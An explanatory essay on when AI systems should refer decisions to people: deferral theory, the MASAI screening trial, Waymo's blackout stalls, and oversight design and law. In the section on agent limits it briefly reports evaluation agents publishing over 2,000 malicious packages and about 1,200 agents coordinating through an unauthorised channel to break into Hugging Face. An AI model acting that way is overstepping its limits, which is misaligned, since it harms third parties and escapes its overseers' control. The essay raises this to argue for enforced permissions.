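Suppose a misread postcode costs a postal service 50 cents and a clerk can read one for 5 cents. Then $c$, the cost of a referral divided by the cost of an error, is 0.1, and the machine should send the clerk every postcode for which its best guess is less than 90% likely to be right. If there are only two possible answers, the best guess is wrong at most half the time, so a referral that costs more than half as much as an error is never worthwhile.

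The rule requires calibrated probabilities. It also uses the same penalty for every referral, however well the person would handle the case. A fixed penalty is reasonable for postcodes, which clerks nearly always read correctly, but not for tasks that people find hard.

### When the person would do worse

*Learning to defer* is a way to train a system that takes the person's accuracy into account. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard objective. With a cost $c$ added for the person's time, it is to minimise

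$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]+r(x)\big(\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]+c\big)\Big].$$

Here $h(x)$ is the model's answer, $m$ is the person's answer and $y$ is the right one. The value of $r(x)$ is 1 if the system refers the case and 0 if it decides. Each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all cases. A mistake costs 1 whoever makes it, and each referral costs $c$ on top. The best policy is to refer a case when

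$$P(m=y\mid x)-c>\max_k P(y=k\mid x),$$

that is, when the person's chance of being right, less the cost of asking her, is higher than the model's.

Suppose a model is 73% sure about one bird photograph and 73% sure about one hotel review, both from the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. Suppose also that people's average accuracy in those experiments applies to both items, and that $c$ is 0.05.

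| | Model right | Person right | Person's chance less cost | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 73% | 81% | 76% | Refer | Refer |
| Hotel review | 73% | 55% | 50% | Refer | Let the model decide |

Under Chow's rule, both cases go to a person, because a 27% chance of error is well above the 5% threshold. But the model should decide on the review despite its uncertainty. It would make 270 mistakes in 1,000 such reviews, while people would make 450, and their time would cost as much as another 50 mistakes.

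To train such a system, a developer needs past cases with the recorded signs, the right answer and the person's answer. A network can then learn to give a share $s_k(x)$ to each possible answer and another, $s_\perp(x)$, to referral, with all the shares adding up to 1. Mou and colleagues build on a loss from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), which leaves out $c$:

$$-\log s_y(x)-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log s_\perp(x).$$

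The first term is small when the right answer has a large share. The second is small when referral has a large share, but it applies only to cases where the person was right. The average loss is lowest when the shares for each answer $k$ and for referral are proportional to $P(y=k\mid x)$ and $P(m=y\mid x)$ respectively, so the system can choose the option with the largest share. For the bird, the ideal shares are 0.73/1.81, or 40%, for the model's best guess and 0.81/1.81, or 45%, for referral.

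### Both estimates come from the past

If a kind of case is missing from the records, so are people's answers to it, and the system can only guess how likely the model and the person are to get it right. Suppose the system can't distinguish a new lung disease from ordinary pneumonia, which the model diagnoses correctly 97% of the time and the radiologist 95%. The system leaves the case to the model, although the radiologist might have noticed something odd. It could also make the opposite mistake and refer a case to someone who knows no more about it than the model does. A detector for unfamiliar inputs might flag the new disease, but it wouldn't show whether the radiologist could diagnose it.

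Private information causes a similar problem. $P(m=y\mid x)$ is the person's average accuracy on cases with the same recorded signs. When the loan officer hears that the factory will close, she can judge its workers' applications much better than usual. The system has no record of what she heard, so it keeps deciding those applications itself.

A person's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their system tracks an expert's recent accuracy and refers fewer cases to her when it is low. But it can learn only from the cases it referred, and only after someone has checked her answers.

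*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same lack of feedback affects the estimate of the model's accuracy. If a system becomes too confident about some kind of question, it stops referring those questions to a person and never receives the answers that would correct it. The paper's method assumes that the model is less accurate than its record suggests until people have reviewed enough cases.

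Neither paper shows how well learned deferral works with real professionals. Mou and colleagues simulated their experts, though they based some on real people's records, and Saketos and colleagues assumed theirs were always right.

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, doubt that uncertain cases should go to an unaided person. They point out that in lending and in predicting reoffending, the person can't foresee the outcome any better than the model can. Referral can also treat groups unequally, because models tend to be less certain about groups with few past records. People in those groups would wait longer for a loan decision and depend more on which loan officer they got. Sargeant and colleagues prefer a system that always shows the person the model's prediction and adds a warning when the model is uncertain. They consider this legally safer in the United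 Kingdom, but don't claim that it leads to better decisions.

There is some experimental evidence that recommendations work better when their design allows for how people will use them. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, had people make 25 hiring decisions with help from different algorithms. People did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that they would follow it only when they were unsure themselves. With its help, they outperformed both people without help and the best algorithm alone. However, the participants weren't experts and the applicants weren't real.

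### Mammograms with one reader or two

The best practical evidence comes from the MASAI trial, which tested a simpler design in Swedish breast screening. The trial compared standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, with a method in which software called Transpara first scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. The software also helped the radiologists spot cancers.

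This is closer to Chow's rule than to learning to defer, because the score estimates the risk of cancer, not the chance that a radiologist will miss it. The software never decides alone, since at least one person reads every mammogram.

The trial's latest results appeared in The Lancet on 31 January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and excluded 19 from the analysis. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Interval cancers are those found between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

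| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, which implies that roughly nine in ten examinations had only one reader.

The trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported screening doesn't raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. It met this aim, with a ratio between the two rates of 0.88 and a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.18. That range includes a small increase, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group.

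Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some might have been found at the next screening, when treatment could have been harder, and others might never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of harmless cancers, so it can't show how many were of each kind. It also can't separate the effect of the routing from the effect of the software's help to radiologists.

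The routing also works less well for interval cancers, the ones that screening had missed. In Norwegian records, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but to only 45% of interval cancers, so more than half of the interval cancers would have gone to a single reader. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% but did no better on interval cancers.

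A more cautious design uses the software only to add human review. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the examination went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The researchers found this design better than ordinary double reading, but it doesn't save reading time.

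Screening also suits referral because women come by appointment, so the clinic knows roughly how many mammograms its radiologists will have to read next week.

### A queue that grows by fifteen cars a minute

Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis sends its remote staff an average of 500 requests for help an hour, and the staff can answer 600. If the cars got into difficulty independently of one another and the average stayed constant, the staff would receive more than 600 requests in an hour less than once in ten years. The company might reasonably conclude that it has enough staff.

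Then a power cut raises the number of requests to 1,500 an hour. The queue grows by 900 an hour, or 15 a minute, so after 20 minutes 300 vehicles are waiting. A car that joins the queue now will wait half an hour for an answer. If power returns then and requests fall back to 500 an hour, the queue shrinks by only 100 an hour and takes three hours to clear. If the power cut lasts a full hour, the queue takes nine hours to clear.

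The cars no longer fail independently, because they all meet the same problem at once. Banks and hospitals can have the same difficulty. If a model rightly refers almost every case to a person in unfamiliar conditions, the organisation suddenly has to find enough people to decide them.

Saketos and colleagues include the queue in the decision. Let $h_j$ be the model's accuracy on questions where it has confidence level $j$, and let $c_e$ be the cost of a wrong answer. The system refers a question when

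$$c_e(1-h_j)>M_t(b),$$

where $M_t(b)$ is the cost of one more referral at time $t$ when $b$ cases are already waiting. It includes the expert's time and the extra delay for later cases. If the queue is full, the system can't refer anything and has to answer by itself.

A long queue therefore makes the system decide more cases alone. This is sensible if its accuracy at each confidence level hasn't changed. The paper assumes this, and also that the difficulty of one question is independent of the difficulty of the next. When something unexpected happens, both assumptions can fail together, and the system then decides more cases alone just when its estimate of its own accuracy is least reliable.

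### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco on a Saturday before Christmas, while Waymo's robotaxis were operating throughout the city. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person for confirmation before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage also caused "a concentrated spike" in requests. The staff fell behind, and cars stood in the road waiting for answers.

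At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on the way to a fire (Mass Transit, 2026). Waymo paused its service at about 6 p.m.

The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car can stop several times, so fewer cars may have been involved. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 instances, or about 4% of the stoppages. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation.

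The people who could have reported these problems also had to wait. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one emergency caller was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo response during storms topic of San Francisco hearing*.

It is hard to tell how far the staff fell short. In January, Waymo's lawyer said the number of cars that had stalled because of the delays was a trade secret, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026). At a city hearing on 2 March, the company declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to vehicles, how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have more capacity.

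Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February, which averages one agent for every 43 vehicles. This average doesn't show how many agents were available to San Francisco that evening, how many requests they received or how long each request took. Most of the agents also couldn't have moved a stopped car, because they only advise the vehicle. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a special team in the United States can move one.

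The queue may not have been the only cause. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. If this happened to many cars, extra staff wouldn't have helped them.

### Letting the cars decide

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it first deployed the cars. Its main remedy was a software update that gives cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions "more decisively", presumably with fewer requests. It also introduced a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

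The rule from Saketos and colleagues shows why this could be right. Suppose a mistake at a junction does as much harm as blocking the junction for 10,000 minutes, and a car is 99.9% sure that it can cross safely. Crossing then does as much harm, on average, as a 10-minute blockage, so the car should ask a person if the answer will take one minute, but cross if it will take 30. The right choice also depends on whether the 99.9% is correct. If the true chance of crossing safely is only 99%, crossing does as much harm, on average, as a 100-minute blockage, and the car should wait even if the answer will take 30 minutes.

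Waymo has a good basis for that estimate at dark traffic lights, since its cars have crossed thousands of them. Power cuts are no longer new, and fewer requests about them leave staff more time for other problems. An earthquake might bring cracked roads, fallen cables and crowds in the street, and records of dark signals contain little about those. If the cars also proceeded without asking more often after an earthquake, they would be relying on confidence that nobody had tested in those conditions.

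Robotaxis caused more trouble in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July. Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) reports that a federal lawmaker proposed standards later that month to stop robotaxis from blocking first responders. In November, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the company had to leave the state's freeways after encounters with construction zones. These events suggest that teaching the cars to handle one kind of surprise did little to prepare them for others. They don't show that the remedy for dark signals failed, because a car can block a street or misjudge roadworks without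 waiting for anyone's answer.

### Somewhere safe to wait

A self-driving car that refers a decision to a person needs a default action until the answer arrives. Stopping for a minute may be safe for one car, but if hundreds stop at once, they block ambulances and each other. The default therefore has to be safe even when every car uses it at the same time and no answer comes.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, had argued before the blackout that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he says that a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, may not deserve to be classed as fully able to drive itself in its area. On this view, the car still relies on a person, even if that person is in a distant office.

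Pulling over to the kerb is usually a better default because it keeps the junction clear, though the passenger still waits. In the earlier calculation, it removes most of the harm from a slow answer, so the car can be cautious for longer. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor quoted by CBS News, said that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but that regulators had required them to have one. He concluded that less human involvement would make the cars safer, but his example supports a narrower conclusion, that a car should be able to reach a safe place without contacting a person.

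A car can't always pull over to a kerb, because there may not be one or traffic may block the way. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff answer requests matters. Helping the car at the front of a line can free ten cars behind it, which can't move until it does, even if staff answer them first. A system that treats each request separately wouldn't account for which cars are blocking others.

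### Staff in reserve

The invented company would need two and a half times as many staff to keep up with 1,500 requests an hour. These staff would have little to do for nearly all of the year, and they would lose practice in the way Bainbridge described. Calling people in from home would be cheaper but slow. With the figures used for the junction, asking a person stops being worthwhile once the wait exceeds ten minutes. That happens when 100 cars are in the queue, a length it reaches in less than seven minutes.

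A company can share staff between cities to handle local emergencies, since a power cut in San Francisco doesn't affect Phoenix. But cars in the other cities then wait longer too, and sharing staff doesn't help if a software fault affects every city at once. If hundreds of cars send requests about dark traffic signals in the same district, one supervisor could also answer them all together, although a mistake would then affect all those cars.

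Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Senator Markey's office argued in a March 2026 report that remote assistance needs much stricter safeguards when nobody in the car can take over. Cummings and Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles, would also require further permits once a fleet passes a certain size. Each added car means one more request for help in a blackout, and testing procedures with 100 cars doesn't show what happens when 1,000 request help at once.

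## Authority, time and information for the people in charge

When a robotaxi stalls, a remote operator responds, but her employer decides how many operators are on shift and whether the car should be on the road. Whether a person can usefully overrule a machine depends largely on choices like these, which managers make long before a problem arises.

### What an override needs

Sargeant and colleagues note that researchers doubt human review most where reviewers lack training, time or background information. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) adds that an overseer needs the power to change what happens and intentions that suit the role. In practice, an employer has to supply five things, and each has an easy but inadequate substitute.

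| What the person needs | A design that supplies it | A design that only appears to |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the model lacks | A loan officer talks to the applicant | She sees the score and the fields it came from |
| Time | She gets only as many files as she can read | She gets every file and a target for clearing them |
| Competence | She often decides cases without the model and learns how they turned out | She takes an online course once |
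| Power to stop the system | She can suspend the model until a committee has looked at it | She can email the supplier while the model carries on |
| No penalty for using that power | Managers review samples of both her overrides and her approvals | Only her overrides go on her record |

The time an employer allows for reviews is easy to check. Suppose eight loan officers each have six hours a day for reviews, and a proper review takes 12 minutes. Together they can review 240 files a day. If the employer sends them 1,000 a day, they have less than three minutes for each, however well trained they are.

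Penalties are harder to see. Suppose a reviewer must approve or reverse a yes-or-no decision and thinks there is a chance $q$ that the model is wrong. She expects blame $B$ if she reverses a correct decision and $b$ if she approves a wrong one. To keep her expected blame low, she should override only if

$$(1-q)B<qb,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad q>\frac{B}{B+b}.$$

If a wrong override and a wrong approval do the customer equal harm, she should override whenever $q$ is above 50%. But if she is blamed four times as much for a wrong override, she will override only when $q$ is above 80%. When $q$ is between 50% and 80%, she approves decisions that she thinks are probably wrong, and her employer records only that she agreed.

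Requiring the person in charge to justify an override may help, since the sales forecasters seemed to do better when they had to defend a large change. The requirement does harm when it applies only to overriding the machine and not to agreeing with it. A quota of overrides would be no better. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes official guidance that decisions should count as automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An employer who made this a target would get more overrides, but many would be arbitrary.

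### From a complaint to a shutdown

Individual reviewers may each see a few odd cases without realising that the model has a general problem. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, give hospitals a checklist for finding such problems. Put in order, its main steps are roughly these:

1. Before launch, the hospital runs the model silently on its own patients, without showing doctors the output.
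2. A committee with both clinical and technical members takes charge of the model.
3. Staff monitor its inputs and outputs, and also its accuracy and calibration once they know the outcomes.
4. Doctors and nurses report anything that looks wrong, and their reports reach the committee.
5. The committee looks for the cause and chooses a remedy, which may be to correct an input, retrain the model or switch it off for a while.

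A silent run can reveal that a model doesn't suit a new setting. One program for diagnosing cataracts was over 98% accurate in a pilot but under 89% accurate in a trial across several hospitals. Monitoring a model's inputs catches changes in how a hospital keeps records. When the United States adopted a new version of the disease classification, the recorded frequency of one in six diagnostic categories immediately changed by more than 20%. In another example from the checklist, a model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly began to perform worse because new software stored the same measurements differently.

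Other changes leave the inputs looking normal. As more people took statins, which lower the risk of heart disease, older formulas for predicting that risk became miscalibrated, and people could detect this only by comparing predictions with outcomes. Staff may know about a change before it affects outcomes. For example, a positive result on older troponin blood tests almost always meant a heart attack, but more sensitive tests are also positive in many other conditions. A cardiologist can tell the committee this on the day the new test arrives.

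Someone also has to decide how large a change should cause concern. Suppose a hospital has 420 patients a day and its sepsis alert normally flags 9% of them. By chance alone, the daily share would have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09\times0.91}{420}}\approx 0.014,$$

or 1.4 percentage points. A limit three standard deviations above the usual rate, at about 13%, would seldom be crossed by accident. Real patients stay for several days, so a hospital should set its limit from its own past variation instead. Crossing the limit doesn't reveal the cause, but staff can then read the charts of 30 flagged patients. With the figures from the earlier sepsis table, they would find about 5 patients with sepsis if a new virus was causing false alarms, and about 22 if there was really more sepsis.

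The checklist's examples show that these failures happen, but not that a committee would have caught them. The best evidence for the later steps is the University of Michigan's suspension of its sepsis alert after nurses complained. But that is only one hospital, and the nurses could hardly have missed the flood of alerts. When a model misses patients, there is no such flood for staff to notice, so a hospital also needs to check some of the cases its model did not flag.

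A complaints channel also needs someone who has the authority to act and who answers promptly. Waymo did not answer its hotline promptly during the San Francisco blackout.

### Working without the model

A committee will hesitate to switch a model off if nobody can do the work without it. In December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The companies sent engineers to the substations to close the circuit breakers by hand, and restored power within about six hours, long before they had repaired their computers. This worked because the breakers still had manual controls and the staff still knew how to use them.

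An office can rehearse working without its model by turning it off for an afternoon. Managers count how many cases the staff decide and later compare those decisions with what the model would have done. If staff get through 60 of 200 urgent cases, the managers know they need either more people or an agreed order for taking the cases. They also learn whether staff can still find the written criteria. Managers would learn much less from a drill with a week's notice and extra staff, because they would have neither in a real failure.

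### Limits on what an agent may do

An AI agent can take hundreds of actions before anyone looks, so its owner has to make some decisions in advance. A shop that lets an agent handle refunds might proceed as follows:

1. It lists the records the agent may read and the ones it may change. The agent needs customers' orders but not the payroll.
2. It sets a ceiling for each refund and another for the day's total.
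3. It lets the agent take steps that are easy to undo, such as drafting a letter, and requires approval for those that aren't, such as deleting an account.
4. It builds these limits into the payment system and the agent's account permissions, where the agent can't change them.
5. It names the person who gets a call when the agent reaches a limit, and decides what the agent does until she answers.

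Instructions alone are a weak limit on what an agent does. Bolling (2026), in *When the machine should stop and call a human*, describes how agents in an OpenAI security evaluation flooded a public software library with more than 2,000 malicious packages while looking for a way to steal passwords. In July, about 1,200 agents coordinated through an unauthorised channel and broke into the company Hugging Face. These agents were being tested on hacking, so an agent that issues refunds is much less likely to do anything similar, but its owner can't rule out any action its permissions allow. Bolling, whose company sells AI tools, also cites a Deloitte survey in which only one company in five had a mature system for governing agents.

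The daily total matters because a series of ordinary actions can add up to a disaster. In late July 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital began installing new software, but it reached only seven of the firm's eight servers. On 1 August, old code on the eighth sent a stream of unwanted orders, and in 45 minutes the firm made over four million trades and lost more than 460 million dollars. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the firm had set a limit of 2 million dollars on the account where the positions were building up, but no automatic control enforced it. Before trading began, one of the firm's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. The firm hadn't designed those emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

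Reversible actions give people time to notice mistakes without having to approve every action. Suppose the shop's agent issues 1,000 refunds a day, averaging 40 dollars, and 2% are wrong. If the shop pays at once, it loses 800 dollars a day. If it holds each payment for a day and somebody notices 60% of the mistakes, it loses 320 dollars, although 980 customers with valid refunds also wait. Whether an action is reversible depends on its consequences as well as on the software. A benefits office can restore a cancelled payment in seconds, but that won't give a tenant back the flat they lost in the meantime.

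### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has special rules for systems that it classes as high-risk, including many that score borrowers or job applicants. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", an overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
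- stay aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for police and border control.

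Organisations that use high-risk systems must also give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If an organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk, as the Act defines it, it must suspend the system and inform the authorities. These articles cover competence and the power to stop a system. They don't explicitly cover time or protection from blame, though "support" could include both.

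*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) objects that the Act uses the word "understand" as if a neural network were a colleague whose reasoning one could follow. This criticism is fair for any duty to know how a large network reached its answer. Knowing the network's limitations is easier. For example, a nurse can learn that an alert is often wrong about patients with a certain condition without knowing anything about the network's parameters.

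None of these duties applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now has them starting on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries being slow to set up enforcement authorities. Systems already on the market by those dates generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Depending on what counts as a significant change, this could reward a company for leaving an old model alone, even though old models are the most likely to have drifted.

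The data protection regulation, or GDPR, already applies. Its Article 22 allows fully automated decisions with serious effects if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person affected explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, that person can at least ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The Commission has proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that member states agreed their position on the wider package in October 2026, but that the European Parliament had not yet adopted one.

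*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that the GDPR focuses on whether a person took part in the decision, while the AI Act focuses on whether oversight works. A supervisor who doesn't approve individual decisions but can spot and stop a failing system may protect people better than a clerk who approves every decision without reading it.

### Evidence before oversight

Green doubts that oversight rules work at all. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed that staff keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. All of these documents rely on people being able to check the algorithms. Green reviews much the same research as the earlier sections and concludes that people mostly can't, and that training reduces automation bias without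 removing it.

Green also objects that a promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a bad system. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that isn't allowed to change any serves no purpose. He thinks that if the court distrusted the score, it should have kept judges from using it until the score was better.

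Green wants agencies to produce evidence before they use an algorithm. An agency would have to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision, and he would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how far people can trust it and how much discretion the decision needs. A reliable algorithm could make routine decisions mostly alone, while people would decide alone if the algorithm was unreliable and the decision needed discretion. In mixed cases people would also decide alone, unless experiments showed that the algorithm helped them. The agency would test how people work with the algorithm, first with members of the public and then with its own staff, before using it on real cases. It would publish the results, and the plan would need approval from an elected body or through a public consultation. Cambridge, Massachusetts,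 already requires its city council's approval before a department uses surveillance technology.

Green's proposal would stop an agency from relying on a reviewer whose usefulness nobody had tested, but it sets a stricter standard for algorithms than for people. Most judges in the bail study did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, so keeping people in sole charge while experiments continue can also lead to worse decisions. Experiments can show whether staff catch planted errors, but one reason to keep staff is to catch errors that nobody would know to plant. The required experiments therefore test routine checking better than they test help in an emergency, which the organisation would have to assess through drills and monitoring after launch.

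### The nearest person takes the blame

In January 2020 the Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. Green recounts that the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, though the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective did poor work, but he hadn't chosen the system.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this pattern a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and those who built it. Her examples include the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France 447.

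In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside marked crossings. The safety driver was looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Federal investigators criticised both the driver and Uber, which had reduced the crew from two people to one and supervised its drivers poorly.

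The driver could have put her phone away, so the idea of a crumple zone doesn't excuse her. But Uber's design needed someone to watch an uneventful road for hours, and Bainbridge had explained decades earlier that even a motivated person can't do that. A fair inquiry would hold each party responsible for what it could have changed. That requires a record of who chose the system, set the workload and approved the limits, as well as who operated the system.

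### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Defenders of human decisions can accept all this evidence and still object to leaving decisions to a machine. A benefits office may have to decide whether a funeral is a good enough reason for missing an appointment. No later event will show whether it decided correctly, so there is nothing for a model to predict. Green accepts the argument that because such cases involve ethics and context, individual justice requires human judgement. The usual reply is that people treat similar cases differently, which is also unjust. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has argued that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would often serve people better than a right to a human one.

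People also value being able to contest a decision. Someone who loses a benefit has an interest in hearing the reasons and answering them, even if her answer changes nothing. Sometimes it will change the decision, because she may know facts that are missing from the file. But the right to contest protects few people against error. Suppose 300 of 10,000 refusals are wrong and a tenth of those 300 people ask for a review. A perfect reviewer would correct 30 errors and leave 270. The complaints can help the other 270 people only if someone looks for a common cause of the errors and has the power to remove it.

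Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts automatically by averaging people's annual income over the year, which made many people with irregular work appear to owe money. From 2017, tribunal members repeatedly ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal against these rulings, but kept using the method for other people until late 2019.

Accountability is another reason to involve a person, because a machine can't resign or answer to a parliament. This supports making a named official responsible for the system, but she doesn't have to approve each decision. If a clerk had to sign every decision instead, he would take the blame for failures he had little power to prevent, which Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

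A right to a hearing after the decision reduces accuracy only a little, because the reviewer sees only the cases that people contest. Giving a person the final word in every case can reduce accuracy much more, and the errors may harm other people. In the bail study, the result was more misconduct before trial. Someone who thinks a defendant is owed a human decision can accept that result, but should say so to the people it would harm.
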